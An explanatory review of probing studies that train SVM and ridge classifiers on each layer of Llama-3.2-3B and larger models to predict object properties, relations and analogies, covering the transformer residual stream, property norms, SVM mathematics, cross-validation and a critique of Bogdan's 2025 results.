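# Testing each layer of a small language model for object properties with linear and support vector machine classifiers

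## Background: activations, property norms and support vector machines

A language model turns each piece of its input text into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer before it predicts the next piece of text. Probing is a way to find out what information those numbers carry. A researcher collects the lists for many inputs, trains a simple classifier to predict a label from them, and takes the classifier's accuracy on new inputs as a measure of how easily the label can be predicted from the numbers. Repeating this at every layer shows how that accuracy changes with depth.

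Inputs for testing object properties can be very short. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, gave texts such as "An apple" to Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, and trained a classifier at each layer to predict properties such as whether the object was edible. Researchers often interpret the layer with the highest accuracy as the one where the model represents the property most strongly. Whether the accuracy supports that interpretation depends first on what numbers the classifier receives, where the labels come from and how the classifier separates the classes.

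### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens. Each token is a whole word or a fragment from a fixed vocabulary. "An apple" might become two tokens, "An" and " apple" (the space belongs to the second), or three, "An", " app" and "le", if the vocabulary has no entry for " apple". The model looks up each token in a table that has a row of learned numbers for every vocabulary entry. The token's row is its input embedding, also called layer 0.

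Older transformers added a second vector to each token's input embedding to mark its position. Most current models apply position inside the attention step instead, according to the interpretability survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In these models, the input embedding of " apple" is the same in every text, much like the static word vectors that older systems such as word2vec produced.

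Each layer then computes two vectors for each token and adds them to the token's current vector. The first comes from attention, the only step in which one token's vector can affect another's. An attention head computes a query from the token's own vector, and a key and a value from the vector at that position and at every earlier one. The dot products of the query with the keys are scaled and converted into weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix, and the outputs of all heads are added together. For " apple", the head can use only the vectors for "An", " apple" itself and, in some models, a marker for the start of the text. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the vectors for "An" are the same whatever noun follows.

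The second vector comes from the feed-forward part, which multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. It processes each token separately, so if the tokenizer splits "apple" into two fragments, only attention can combine information from them. In that case, no single vector at layer 0 represents the fruit.

Both parts add to the vector that was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After l layers its value for one token is

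xₗ = x₀ + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (aₗ + fₗ)

where x₀ is the input embedding, and aₖ and fₖ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer k. The formula leaves out the normalisation that rescales the vector on its way into each part, a simplification that both Elhage and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues make.

Because the stream is a sum, whatever a layer adds stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by adding the negative of earlier contributions. The stream also has no preferred axes, since one could rotate all the vectors, and every matrix that acts on them, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to stand for "edible", and a probe has to use a weighted combination of all the coordinates.

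"The activations at layer 5" can refer to several different vectors. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) distinguish eight places within each layer where one can take a vector, including the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream after both. Across more than 144,000 probing runs on vision and language models, they found that choosing the place and the layer together improved accuracy considerably more than choosing the layer alone. Odonnat and colleagues count layers from zero and take the stream as it leaves a layer, while Bogdan took it as it enters, so the layer at which a peak is reported can shift by one.

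A probe also needs one vector per object, but a word split into several tokens has a vector for each token. One can keep the last token's vector or, as Bogdan did, average the vectors of all the word's tokens.

### Labels from property norms

Training a classifier for "is edible" requires human judgements about which objects are edible. Psychologists have collected such judgements for decades as property norms, which are lists of what people write down when they see the name of a thing. Bogdan took his labels from *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013), which were collected at Cambridge.

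The Cambridge group collected its property norms from 123 native speakers of British English aged 18 to 40, who worked online from home in sessions of about an hour, with 30 concepts per session. For each concept, such as "zebra", participants picked a relation from a menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of", or a blank for anything else), completed the phrase, and repeated this until they had at least five properties. Thirty people saw each concept. The researchers selected 866 concepts and had completed 638 at publication. They tried to include at least one related concept for each. An earlier American set had *dandelion* as its only flower, which made "is a flower" seem unique to dandelions, so the Cambridge group added buttercup, daisy and others.

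The researchers cleaned the free-text answers before counting them. Software removed words like "very" and split compound answers, so that "has a long neck" also yielded "has a neck". The researchers then merged synonyms by hand, treating "made of cloth", "made of material" and "made of fabric" as one property. The released norms include every property that at least two of the thirty people produced, whereas the threshold in the earlier American norms was five.

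In the list for *turtle* before the hand-merging, 23 people wrote that it has a shell, 18 that it swims, 8 that it is green, 7 that it is slow and 2 that it is shy. One person wrote that it is cold-blooded, which falls below the cutoff. Ten wrote that it is a reptile. Devereux and colleagues tag such category labels separately because psychologists do not usually count them as true properties. They excluded these labels from their own analyses but kept them in the files, so anyone who builds a probing dataset has to decide whether to include labels such as "is a fruit".

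For a classifier, each count becomes 1 if enough people listed the property for that object, and 0 otherwise. The fragment below shows the format. Its entries are illustrative, except for the two ones for *turtle*, which match the counts above.

| Object | is edible | is green | has a shell | made of fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cabbage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| turtle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
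| sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column supplies the labels for one probe, and the property's base rate is the share of ones in that column. A zero means that people did not mention the property, but the object may still have it.

Different people also produce different tables. For the 415 concepts that the Cambridge and American norms share, Devereux and colleagues applied the American cutoff of five to both sets. The Cambridge participants still produced about two more properties per concept. The researchers also computed how similar each pair of concepts was within each set, and the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.62. That is clear agreement, but the properties listed could still depend a fair amount on who was asked, which adds noise to probe accuracy.

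### Probes and where they came from

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard definition of a probe. A model f turns an input x into internal vectors, with fₗ(x) the vector at layer l. A probe is a separate classifier g that maps fₗ(x) to some property z. The researcher trains g on labelled examples without changing f. The score depends on g, f and the data behind each, so an accuracy of 88% "at layer 5" is a result for a particular combination of model, classifier, objects and labels, not for the layer alone.

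The first studies of this kind used static word vectors, which have no layers to compare. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, evaluated such vectors in several languages. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tried to recover facts about places from word2vec vectors, a task similar to the object-property experiments. They looked up the attributes of 260 countries and 1,645 cities in Freebase, a public database of facts, and trained one classifier per attribute. They then tested the classifiers on places that were not in the training data.

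For yes/no attributes of countries, the classifiers were right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for a baseline that always gave the more common answer and 96% for a model given the database entries themselves as input. For cities, the same baseline reached 97%, because most attributes applied to very few cities, and the classifiers reached 99%. These gains in accuracy are small. But for countries, the F-score, which gives no credit for correct "no" answers, rose from 0.13 with the baseline to 0.51 with the classifiers, so the word vectors contained a good deal of information about the attributes.

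A probe can predict a property well because the vectors encode something else that correlates with it. For example, the classifiers in Gupta and colleagues' study predicted international calling codes well, although a country's calling code has no obvious effect on how people write about it. Gupta and colleagues found that this was because the vectors encoded geography, and calling codes follow geography (those that start with 2 are in Africa). The classifiers did worse than the baseline on numeric ISO country codes, which run roughly in alphabetical order.

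Over the next few years, other groups applied the method to translation systems and to vectors for whole sentences. The idea of comparing layers came from computer vision. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to every layer of an image-recognition network and introduced the term "probe" for these classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once without changing it. At layer k, with activations hₖ, the probe computes the probability of each class as softmax(W hₖ + b). Training changes only W and b.

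In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into the ImageNet classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. This is less surprising given that the network was trained to predict the same labels from its last layer. Llama-3.2-3B was trained to predict the next token, which does not require its last layer to separate edible things from inedible ones. Odonnat and colleagues make the general point that the final layer may well be best in a model built for one task but need not be in a model built for many. Accuracy in classifying edibility can therefore peak at any layer.

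### The support vector machine

The object-property experiments often use a support vector machine (SVM) as the classifier. Each object i has an activation vector xᵢ at the layer under test and a label yᵢ, which is +1 if the object has the property and −1 if it does not. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and an offset b. It computes the score w·xᵢ + b and, if the score is positive, predicts that the object has the property. The points that score exactly zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in the thousands of dimensions that a residual stream can have.

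If one boundary separates the two classes perfectly, infinitely many others do as well. An SVM picks the one with the widest empty band around it. The distance from object i to the boundary is |w·xᵢ + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so one is free to choose the scale at which the nearest objects on either side score exactly +1 and −1. Those objects then lie 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, and the band, called the margin, is 2/‖w‖ wide. A wide margin means a short w. Minimising ½‖w‖² gives the same answer as minimising ‖w‖ and makes for easier algebra, which leads to the problem

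minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every object i.

Real data may not separate, and even where they do, one odd object can force a very narrow band. The soft-margin SVM gives each object an allowance ξᵢ for falling short and charges for its use:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

An object outside the band on its correct side has ξᵢ = 0. One inside the band but still on the correct side has a value between 0 and 1, and one on the wrong side has a value above 1. The researcher sets the constant C, which is the penalty per unit of allowance. Raising C reduces violations but narrows the margin.

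Suppose two edible objects have activations (2,0) and (2,1), two inedible ones have activations (0,0) and (0,1), and C = 1. Only the first number distinguishes the groups. With w = (w₁, w₂), the constraint for (2,0) without any allowance is 2w₁ + b ≥ 1, and the constraint for (0,0) is −b ≥ 1. Adding them gives w₁ ≥ 1. The shortest w that satisfies this is (1,0), and the two constraints then require b = −1. The other two objects also meet their constraints. The edible objects score 2 − 1 = 1 and the inedible ones score 0 − 1 = −1. The boundary is the vertical line where the first number equals 1, and the margin is 2/1 = 2 wide, which is the whole gap between the groups. A new object at (1.5, 0.3) scores 0.5, so the classifier predicts that it is edible. If it were actually inedible, its ξ against this boundary would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

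Lowering C to 0.1 shrinks the optimal w to (0.4, 0) and widens the margin to 5. The margin is now wider than the gap between the classes, so some objects must lie inside it. With C this low, shrinking w lowers the SVM's objective by more than the penalty for those objects raises it, even though the classes separate cleanly.

The name comes from a feature of the solution. The optimal w is always a weighted sum of training objects,

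w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C,

and αᵢ is zero for every object that lies strictly outside the band on its correct side. The objects with non-zero αᵢ are the support vectors. In the example at C = 1, the objects (2,0) and (0,0) suffice with α = ½ each, since ½(2,0) − ½(0,0) = (1,0). Deleting the other two would change nothing.

Substituting this sum into the score shows that the classifier uses activations only in dot products xᵢ·x. A kernel is a function K(xᵢ, x) that replaces the dot product. The linear kernel is the dot product. The popular radial kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), measures closeness, with γ setting how quickly its value falls with distance, and it allows curved boundaries. Suppose edible objects lay at (0,0) and (1,1) and inedible ones at (0,1) and (1,0). No straight line separates them, but a radial SVM can. Accuracy with a linear kernel therefore reflects linear accessibility,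 meaning how well a weighted sum and a threshold recover the property. Accuracy with a radial kernel is a looser measure because the boundary can curve.

SVMs are also sensitive to the scale of their inputs. If the activations at one layer were ten times as large as at another but otherwise identical, the same boundary would need a w one tenth as long, which would have the same effect as multiplying C by 100. A fixed C can therefore set a different trade-off between a wide margin and few errors at different layers. One remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as Odonnat and colleagues did before probing their vision models.

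Probing studies also commonly use two methods related to the SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression. Logistic regression uses the same kind of score s but converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Every training object has some influence on the fit, however far it lies from the boundary. Ridge regression predicts a number, such as a rating from 1 to 4, and is fitted by minimising squared error plus a penalty on ‖w‖².

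### Cross-validation

We learn little from a probe's accuracy on the objects it was trained on. Activation vectors often have far more coordinates than there are objects in the norms, so a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Alain and Bengio warned in 2016 that measurements from a probe that merely overfits would be "entirely meaningless", and they preferred error on held-out data for that reason.

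With only a few hundred objects, setting aside a large test set leaves few for training. K-fold cross-validation avoids this by using every object for both training and testing. The researcher divides the objects into k groups of about equal size, trains a probe on k − 1 of them, tests it on the remaining group, and repeats until each group has been the test set once. With 300 objects and six folds, this produces six probes, each trained on 250 objects and tested on the other 50. Every object receives exactly one prediction, from a probe that was not trained on it, and the share of correct predictions is the cross-validated accuracy.

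The rotation protects against memorised objects only if all texts about the same object are in the same fold. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a study of how language models revise text in response to feedback, used ridge probes on Llama 3.1 8B with 288 inputs built from 72 cases, and kept all inputs from the same case in one fold. It chose the penalty strength by cross-validation at layer 32, the last layer, and used that strength for all layers.

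Choosing a layer by its accuracy raises a similar problem, which cross-validation within each layer does not remove. In the same study, a probe for the size of a required correction accounted for 8% of the variance at layer 32 of the base model and 62% at layer 14. Layer 14 was picked as the best of many layers on the same data that produced the 62%, so some of its lead may be luck. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* describes its best-layer values as biased upwards and bases its main estimates on the layer fixed in advance. The peak of an accuracy-by-layer curve can be biased upwards for the same reason.

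## The layer-by-layer experiment on Llama-3.2-3B

Researchers often describe a language model as a hierarchy in which early layers handle syntax, middle layers begin to handle meaning, and late layers combine information from across the text. Bogdan wanted to check this on current models, because most of the layer-by-layer evidence came from older ones such as BERT, a transformer from 2018. Most studies had also followed only one kind of information, so he tested several, from the properties of single objects to analogies between pairs of them. He worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers.

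The object-property test was the first of Bogdan's five experiments. He released the preprint in January 2025 and, about two months later, posted a revised account on the web forum LessWrong, with results from two more models and a few differences in method.

### The procedure

1. Choose the objects and properties. Bogdan took 300 objects from the Cambridge norms, the ones with the most properties, and 20 of the most common properties. That makes 300 × 20 = 6,000 labels.
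2. Write a two-word text for each object, such as "An apple", and run it through the model.
3. At each of the 28 layers, save three vectors for the object: the residual stream as it enters the layer, the output of the attention part, and the output of the feed-forward part. If the object's name has several tokens, average their vectors.
4. Pick one property, one layer and one of the three places, and measure how accurately SVMs predict the property there, using six-fold cross-validation on the 300 objects.
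5. Repeat step 4 for every combination of property, layer and place.
6. For each layer and place, average the accuracies of the 20 properties, and plot the averages against depth.

The model processes 300 very short texts, which yield 300 × 28 × 3 = 25,200 vectors. There are 20 × 28 × 3 = 1,680 combinations of property, layer and place, and each needs six SVMs, for a total of 10,080. Averaging the 1,680 accuracies over the 20 properties gives 84 points, which form three curves of 28 points each. The main finding is about the shape of the residual stream curve.

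Two of the choices affect what that curve can show. Choosing objects with long lists of properties probably made the labels more balanced than they would be for 300 random objects, because such objects are more likely to have any given common property. Bogdan also took the stream as it enters each layer, so his 28 stream vectors run from the input embedding to the input of the last layer and exclude the stream after the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next token.

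### The shape of the curves

Bogdan gives the accuracies only in plots and describes the curves. In the residual stream, average accuracy rises from the input embedding to a peak in layers 2–7, then declines, and rises again in the final layers. Accuracy in the feed-forward outputs also peaks early, falls, and rises at the end. The classifiers can predict the properties from the attention outputs too, even though a text like "An apple" has no second object for attention to relate to the first.

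He offers conjectures to explain each of these findings but did not test them. He suggests that accuracy rises and then falls because the model's representations become steadily more abstract with depth. They would mostly concern individual objects in layers 2–7 and something broader afterwards, which would lower accuracy. Abstraction may decrease again at the end because the model has to predict a specific next word. He notes that earlier layer-by-layer studies found a similar rise, fall and brief final rise, which makes the pattern more credible but does little to explain it.

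The fall in accuracy has at least one other possible explanation. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector that enters layer 20 may still contain everything that made edibility easy to predict at layer 5, plus the additions of 15 more layers. With only 250 training objects, an SVM may find the relevant direction less accurately among all this other variation. Accuracy would then fall even though the model had not discarded the property or made it more abstract.

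The low starting accuracy is more surprising, because the input embedding of " apple" has not yet been mixed with anything else and so might seem the best place to find facts about apples. Bogdan suggests that input embeddings may have a structure that suits syntax better than meaning, or that the first layers may be joining words that the tokenizer has split, so that "app" and "le" become a representation of the fruit. He does not report results for single-token names alone, which would test the second idea. If accuracy still rose over the first few layers for those names, joining fragments could not be the whole explanation.

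He suggests that the attention outputs reflect the object through its query vector. With different queries, "apple" and "hammer" could draw different mixtures from the same few tokens. More directly, an attention head can give weight to the object's own position, where the value is the object's normalised vector multiplied by a matrix. The output would then contain a transformed copy of information already in the stream, so a probe could predict edibility from it even if attention had computed nothing new about the object.

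### From the highest accuracy to the strongest representation

In the preprint, Bogdan treats high accuracy as a sign that a layer expresses the information in a label. In the forum version, he states a stronger rule, that the layers with the most accurate classifiers represent the property most. He then uses the layer where accuracy peaks to measure how abstract a property is. He reasons that if accuracy for object properties peaks in layers 2–7, the model has reached the level of individual objects by then, and anything that peaks later is more abstract.

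The objects and labels are the same at every layer, so if accuracy differs between layers by more than chance, something about the activations must differ. But saying that the layer with the highest accuracy "most represents" a property suggests that the model contains more of the property there or relies on it more, and accuracy measures neither directly. An SVM does well when the two groups of objects lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. Accuracy can drop because the groups have moved closer together, which sounds like a weaker representation. It can also drop because the spread has grown, or because the activations have changed in scale while C stayed the same, and neither of these sounds much like a weaker representation.

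The peak is also harder to interpret because accuracy is averaged over 20 properties. Suppose the accuracy for "is edible" were 92% at layer 2, 90% at layer 4 and 84% at layer 7, and the accuracy for "made of metal" were 84%, 90% and 92% at those layers (these numbers are invented). The averages would be 88%, 90% and 88%, with a peak at layer 4, although neither property peaks there. Bogdan also plots each property separately, but his conclusion is about item-level meaning in general, and the range he gives for it covers six of the 28 layers.

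The average also depends more on some properties than on others. If 150 of the 300 objects have a property, always giving the same answer scores 50%, and a probe can improve on that by up to 50 percentage points. If only 30 have it, always answering "no" scores 90%, and a probe can improve on that by at most 10 points. The curve for the rarer property will usually be flatter, so the more evenly split properties have more influence on where the average peaks.

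### Relations between two items, and analogies

Bogdan ran the same kind of test on information involving more than one object, because a single peak cannot show that abstraction increases with depth.

Experiment 2A tested whether the model's activations could predict how likely an object is to be found in a scene. In an earlier study by his research group, participants had rated 342 object-scene pairs, built from 114 objects and 114 scenes, on a scale from 1 ("Very unlikely") to 4 ("Very likely"). A tractor on a farm is likely, a bug in a desert moderately likely, and a poker table in a prison unlikely. He wrote each pair as "In a {SCENE}, an {OBJECT}", took the activations at the object, and trained ridge regressions to predict the average rating. The scene has to come first because the activations at the object can't contain information about later tokens.

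All pairs with the same object went into the same fold, so the regression could not simply learn that tractors, for example, tend to get high ratings. Pairs were not grouped by scene. The 342 pairs cover 114 scenes, so each scene occurs three times on average, and a regression could still benefit from learning which scenes had high or low ratings overall, if any did.

The ratings were easiest to predict from the residual stream at layer 11. A second version of the texts, "A {SCENE} and {OBJECT}", gave a similar result. Accuracy fell less after this peak than it did for object properties. Bogdan suggests that scenes may be relevant to a whole text, which would keep them represented in deep layers, but he did not test this.

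In Experiment 2B, he used ratings of how related two words are, such as "church" and "organ". There were only 60 pairs, each written in both orders to make 120 texts. The preprint describes an SVM, which needs two classes, so he must have divided the four-point ratings into related and unrelated pairs, but he does not give the cutoff. Accuracy peaked at about the same depth as in Experiment 2A and then dropped much more sharply. In Experiment 2C, a narrower test of whether an animal would eat a food, accuracy peaked at layer 10.

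For Experiment 2B, Bogdan does not say whether both orders of a pair were in the same fold. If they were not, an SVM could train on "A church and organ" and be tested on "An organ and church", which has the same words and label. *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, a guide he wrote later in 2025 for people who study the internal workings of models, shows how large this kind of problem can become. He trained a classifier on the layer-10 activations for every token in a small model's answers to 50 exam questions, to tell which answer a token came from. With ordinary five-fold cross-validation, it was right over 90% of the time, against about 2% by chance, because neighbouring tokens have very similar activations. The effect in Experiment 2B is probably much smaller, since reversing a pair changes which word comes last, but with 60 pairs it could still matter.

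Experiment 3 used analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". Bogdan generated 50 of them with chatbots and wrote each in four valid orders, which gives 200 valid texts. He then made two kinds of invalid analogy:

- In the easy kind, the second and fourth words change places: "Like a seed and a chicken, an egg and a tree". Neither pair makes sense any more, so one can spot the error by looking at either pair alone.
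- In the hard kind, the third and fourth words change places: "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Both pairs are still related, but the second now runs from adult to young while the first runs from young to adult. One has to compare the pairs to notice.

A valid analogy and its invalid version contain exactly the same words, so a probe cannot succeed just by learning that certain words occur in valid analogies.

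Bogdan first trained SVMs on the activations at the second word, where only the first pair is available. Accuracy at separating valid from easy invalid texts peaked around layer 10, as in the other tests of two-item relations. At the fourth word, accuracy peaked slightly later, at about layer 12 according to the forum version. Accuracy on the hard analogies peaked similarly late. Bogdan acknowledges that this difference is subtler than the one between single objects and pairs, and the ranges in his summary overlap (layers 8–12 for relations and 10–15 for analogies).

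He takes the order of the peaks as evidence that abstraction increases with depth, but part of this order follows from how transformers work. The input embedding of " apple" can already contain a good deal of information about apples. In "A farm and tractor", the input embedding of " tractor" contains nothing about the farm. Attention has to move that information to " tractor" before a probe there can predict whether the two go together, and later layers may need to process it further. An analogy requires information from four words, and the model has to relate the words within each pair before it can compare the pairs. We should therefore expect later peaks for tasks that combine more words, even if the model had no general tendency to move from concrete to abstract. If we call this combining of information abstraction, the result is less surprising.

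Grammar does not fit the hierarchy neatly either. In a footnote, Bogdan reports that past, present and future tense were easiest to distinguish in layers 3–5, and correct and incorrect grammar (e.g. "I are") in layers 3 and 4. Both ranges lie inside the range for object properties, whereas the standard account puts syntax before meaning. Accuracy in distinguishing simple from perfect tense rose until layer 14 and then stayed at its maximum. Bogdan considered the grammar results inconclusive and left them out of the main text.

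The closest independent test of the relation results is *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), which used linear probes on Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 to detect relations such as antonymy (hot, cold), synonymy (big, large) and hypernymy (apple, fruit). For every relation and model, the centre of mass of the curve was near the middle of the network. This appears to agree with Bogdan, whose range for relations runs from 29% to 43% of the model's depth, but a completely flat curve would also have its centre of mass in the middle. The peaks were broad and their order differed between models, which makes it harder to treat a relation's exact peak layer as a measure of how abstract the relation is.

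### Objects followed by 100 words of filler

In Experiment 4, Bogdan tried to find out what the second half of the model does. He repeated the earlier tests with about 100 words of filler after the original text. A text about a church and an organ, for example, continued with "are here" and then several sentences about pondering an issue, ending with the word "explore". The filler was always the same, apart from small changes to keep the opening grammatical. He trained classifiers on the activations at "explore" to predict the same labels as before, such as whether the object in the first sentence was edible.

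Accuracy was still well above chance, so the vector for "explore" contained some information about an object mentioned 100 words earlier. But the peaks moved to deeper layers in all the tests. Accuracy hardly changed when he put the filler before the object or pair instead of after it.

The architecture again partly explains why information about the object is available at a later layer at "explore" than at " apple". At layer 0, the vector for "explore" is the same in every text, so a probe can only make the same guess each time. Information about the object can reach "explore" only through attention, either directly from the object's position or through the words in between. Attention at layer 10, for example, can copy only what the earlier positions contain as they enter that layer.

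This experiment also creates a problem for using peak layers to measure abstraction, because the peak for "is edible" is deeper in the long text than in the short one, even though the property is equally abstract in both. Bogdan considers the shift consistent with late layers handling information from the whole document, but he doubts that it is true abstraction, because the labels concern only basic facts from the first sentence. He suggests that deep layers may instead compress whatever came earlier, even if it has no bearing on what comes next. The forum version describes this as a lossy compression of local information.

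The layers where a property peaks depend on where in the text the activations are taken. In Llama-3.2-3B, edibility peaks in layers 2–7 at the object's name in a two-word text, but in different layers at the end of a paragraph. It would be a mistake to say that the model represents edibility in layers 2–7 without specifying the text and position.

Bogdan hopes his map of the layers will help people choose where to extract embeddings or where to steer a model by changing its activations. He speculates that adding the pattern for a concept mentioned much earlier to the deep layers might nudge a model without making it fixate on the concept. He did not test this idea, because none of his experiments changed any activations.

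### The 70-billion-parameter model

For Experiment 5, Bogdan repeated several of the tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Its best accuracies were similar to the small model's for object-scene likelihood and word relatedness, and higher for the food-and-animal task, the hard analogies and all the tests with filler.

The large model may well represent the harder relations better, but large models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more features for fitting any set of labels. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, accuracy on random controls increased with model size, although it stayed below the accuracy for most real relations. Without similar controls for the two Llama models, we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better representation of relations.

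More surprisingly, the curves for all four tests of relations and analogies in short texts had two peaks, one around layers 12–16 and another around layers 25–33. The peaks were clearest in the attention and feed-forward outputs. None of the small model's curves had this shape. The table shows the ranges from both models, as layer numbers and as fractions of the total number of layers.

| Model | What the probe predicts | Peak layers | Share of depth |
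|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | properties of one object | 2–7 | 7–25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | relations between two items | 8–12 | 29–43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | four-item analogies | 10–15 | 36–54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | relations and analogies, first peak | 12–16 | 15–20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | relations and analogies, second peak | 25–33 | 31–41% |

The large model's second peak is at nearly the same relative depth as the small model's only peak for relations. This may be a coincidence, since layers 35% of the way through two different models don't necessarily have the same function. But if the match is real, the large model's early peak is the one the small model lacks.

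If the peaks are a guide to abstraction, as Bogdan treats them for the small model, the double peak would mean that abstraction rises, falls and then rises again. To investigate the dip, he compared seven tests on the large model, three of which used filler. He standardised each curve of attention-output accuracies across the 80 layers so that he could overlay curves with different accuracy levels. The short-text curves dipped where the filler curves rose, and the filler curves peaked near the second short-text peak. In the residual stream, the filler curves peaked around layer 35.

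He offers two explanations, both of which he calls speculation. The model might have two hierarchies, one that works up from syntax to the meaning of a phrase or sentence, and another that uses the first to build a representation of the wider context. Or the model might interrupt its processing of the local relation to process the wider context, then use the result to update the relation. The second explanation is a little odd for the short texts, which have almost no wider context.

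*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a loose parallel from a different kind of test. It used linear probes to identify the input token from its activations, and evaluated sentence embeddings from each layer on a standard set of tasks. The token was easiest to identify in the earliest layers, but the later results did not progress smoothly from words to meaning. This supports the general point that abstraction need not increase with depth, though it does not reproduce the double peak.

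Bogdan describes the double peak as emerging only once models are large enough. Comparing his two Llama models cannot establish this on its own, because the larger one, unlike the smaller one, had been further trained to follow instructions. Meta had released Llama 3.3 only in that form.

The forum version adds two more models. The results for the large Llama recurred in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers but comes from a different developer, so the double peak is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. The results did not recur in DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward networks in a layer. A large number of parameters is therefore not enough to produce a double peak. It might depend on having 80 layers or on having a single feed-forward network in each layer, but three models are too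 few to tell which.

Bogdan also noticed that the attention-output accuracies of the large model zigzag from layer to layer, mostly after layer 40. He calculated the change in accuracy between each layer and the next, and found that consecutive changes were negatively correlated, at −0.33 on average, so a rise tended to be followed by a fall. Changes further apart were almost uncorrelated. He interprets this as a sign that neighbouring layers coordinate, specialising in different information.

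A zigzag of this kind does not require any coordination. Suppose each layer's accuracy is a nearly flat trend plus an amount eₗ that is peculiar to layer l, and suppose these amounts are independent and have variance σ². The change from layer l to the next is eₗ₊₁ − eₗ, and the following change is eₗ₊₂ − eₗ₊₁. The term eₗ₊₁ occurs in both with opposite signs, so the covariance of the two changes is −σ². Each change has variance 2σ², so their correlation is

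−σ² / 2σ² = −0.5.

Changes further apart share no term, so their correlation is zero. Independent variation between layers, including measurement noise, therefore produces a pattern much like the one he found. The small model's curves had an even stronger negative correlation, −0.41.

His better evidence is that the large model's ups and downs tended to occur at the same layers in different tests. The changes correlated at 0.31 on average between tests, compared with 0.06 in the small model. Noise alone would not usually produce this, unless the tests shared it because they used some of the same words. So some attention layers in the large model probably carry more of this information than their neighbours. But they could differ without any coordination, just because each layer learned different tasks during training.

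### Differences between the versions and missing details

The preprint and the forum version report the same peak for object properties, layers 2–7, but describe slightly different methods. In the preprint, Bogdan averages the vectors of all the tokens in an object's name, and mentions that "loose analyses" had favoured this over using the last token alone. The forum version describes using the last token. The two methods differ only for names with more than one token, and most at layer 0, where the last token of "apple" might be "le", which has little to do with fruit. Bogdan may have run the experiment separately with each method, in which case the agreement between the versions is mildly reassuring, or he may have run it once and described it inaccurately in one version.

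For word relatedness, the preprint describes an SVM, while the forum version describes a ridge regression. Ridge regression seems the better choice because it can use the full range of the ratings and doesn't need a cutoff between related and unrelated pairs. The peak is in about the same place in both versions.

The forum version also reports that "An apple" works slightly better than "apple" alone, by about 1–2% in accuracy. He thinks the bit of grammar helps the model represent the object. There may be a simpler reason, such as a bare word being an unusual way to start a text. If he means percentage points, the gain is 3–6 more objects classified correctly out of 300 for an average property. This is one of the few indications in either version of how large a difference in accuracy the experiment can detect, but sampling error could easily be as large for a single property.

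The text of the preprint leaves out several details that one would need to repeat or evaluate Experiment 1:

- It does not specify the SVM's kernel. Bogdan writes that his analyses look for information that the model encodes "linearly", which suggests a linear kernel, but he doesn't state that he used one.
- It gives neither the value of C nor any rescaling of the activations for this experiment, so the SVMs may in effect have had different settings at different layers.
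- It does not give the base rates of the 20 properties, so one cannot work out from the text what a constant guess would score, or how far above that score the peak is.
- It mentions no error bars or other measure of uncertainty for the accuracies, and no test of whether the peak layers are reliably better than the layers around them.
- It reports no results with shuffled labels.

He had not released the code when he posted the forum version, though he offered to prepare it if people were interested.

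The experiment didn't use shuffled labels, though he later strongly recommended them. In *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, he calls permutation tests the "gold standard" for checking an unusual analysis. These tests repeat the whole analysis more than 100 times, each time with labels assigned to the examples at random, to see what results meaningless labels produce. If the real result is only in the top 20% of these, its p-value is 0.20. He also advises treating a probe's accuracy as an effect size, which is meaningful only in context.

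Repeating Experiment 1 with shuffled labels even 100 times would require about a million more SVMs. Each would train on only 250 objects, so the amount of computing would be large but reasonable, and testing only the residual stream would reduce it. Shuffled labels would show how well the procedure scores when there is nothing to find. Showing that layer 5 is better than layer 12 would still require comparing the two layers' predictions for the same objects.

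Bogdan submitted the preprint on 13 January 2025, and as of February 2026 its record listed only that version and no journal publication. Nobody seems to have published a replication of Experiment 1 with the same model, objects and properties. There is more evidence on whether the early peak recurs with other models and other ways of presenting a word.

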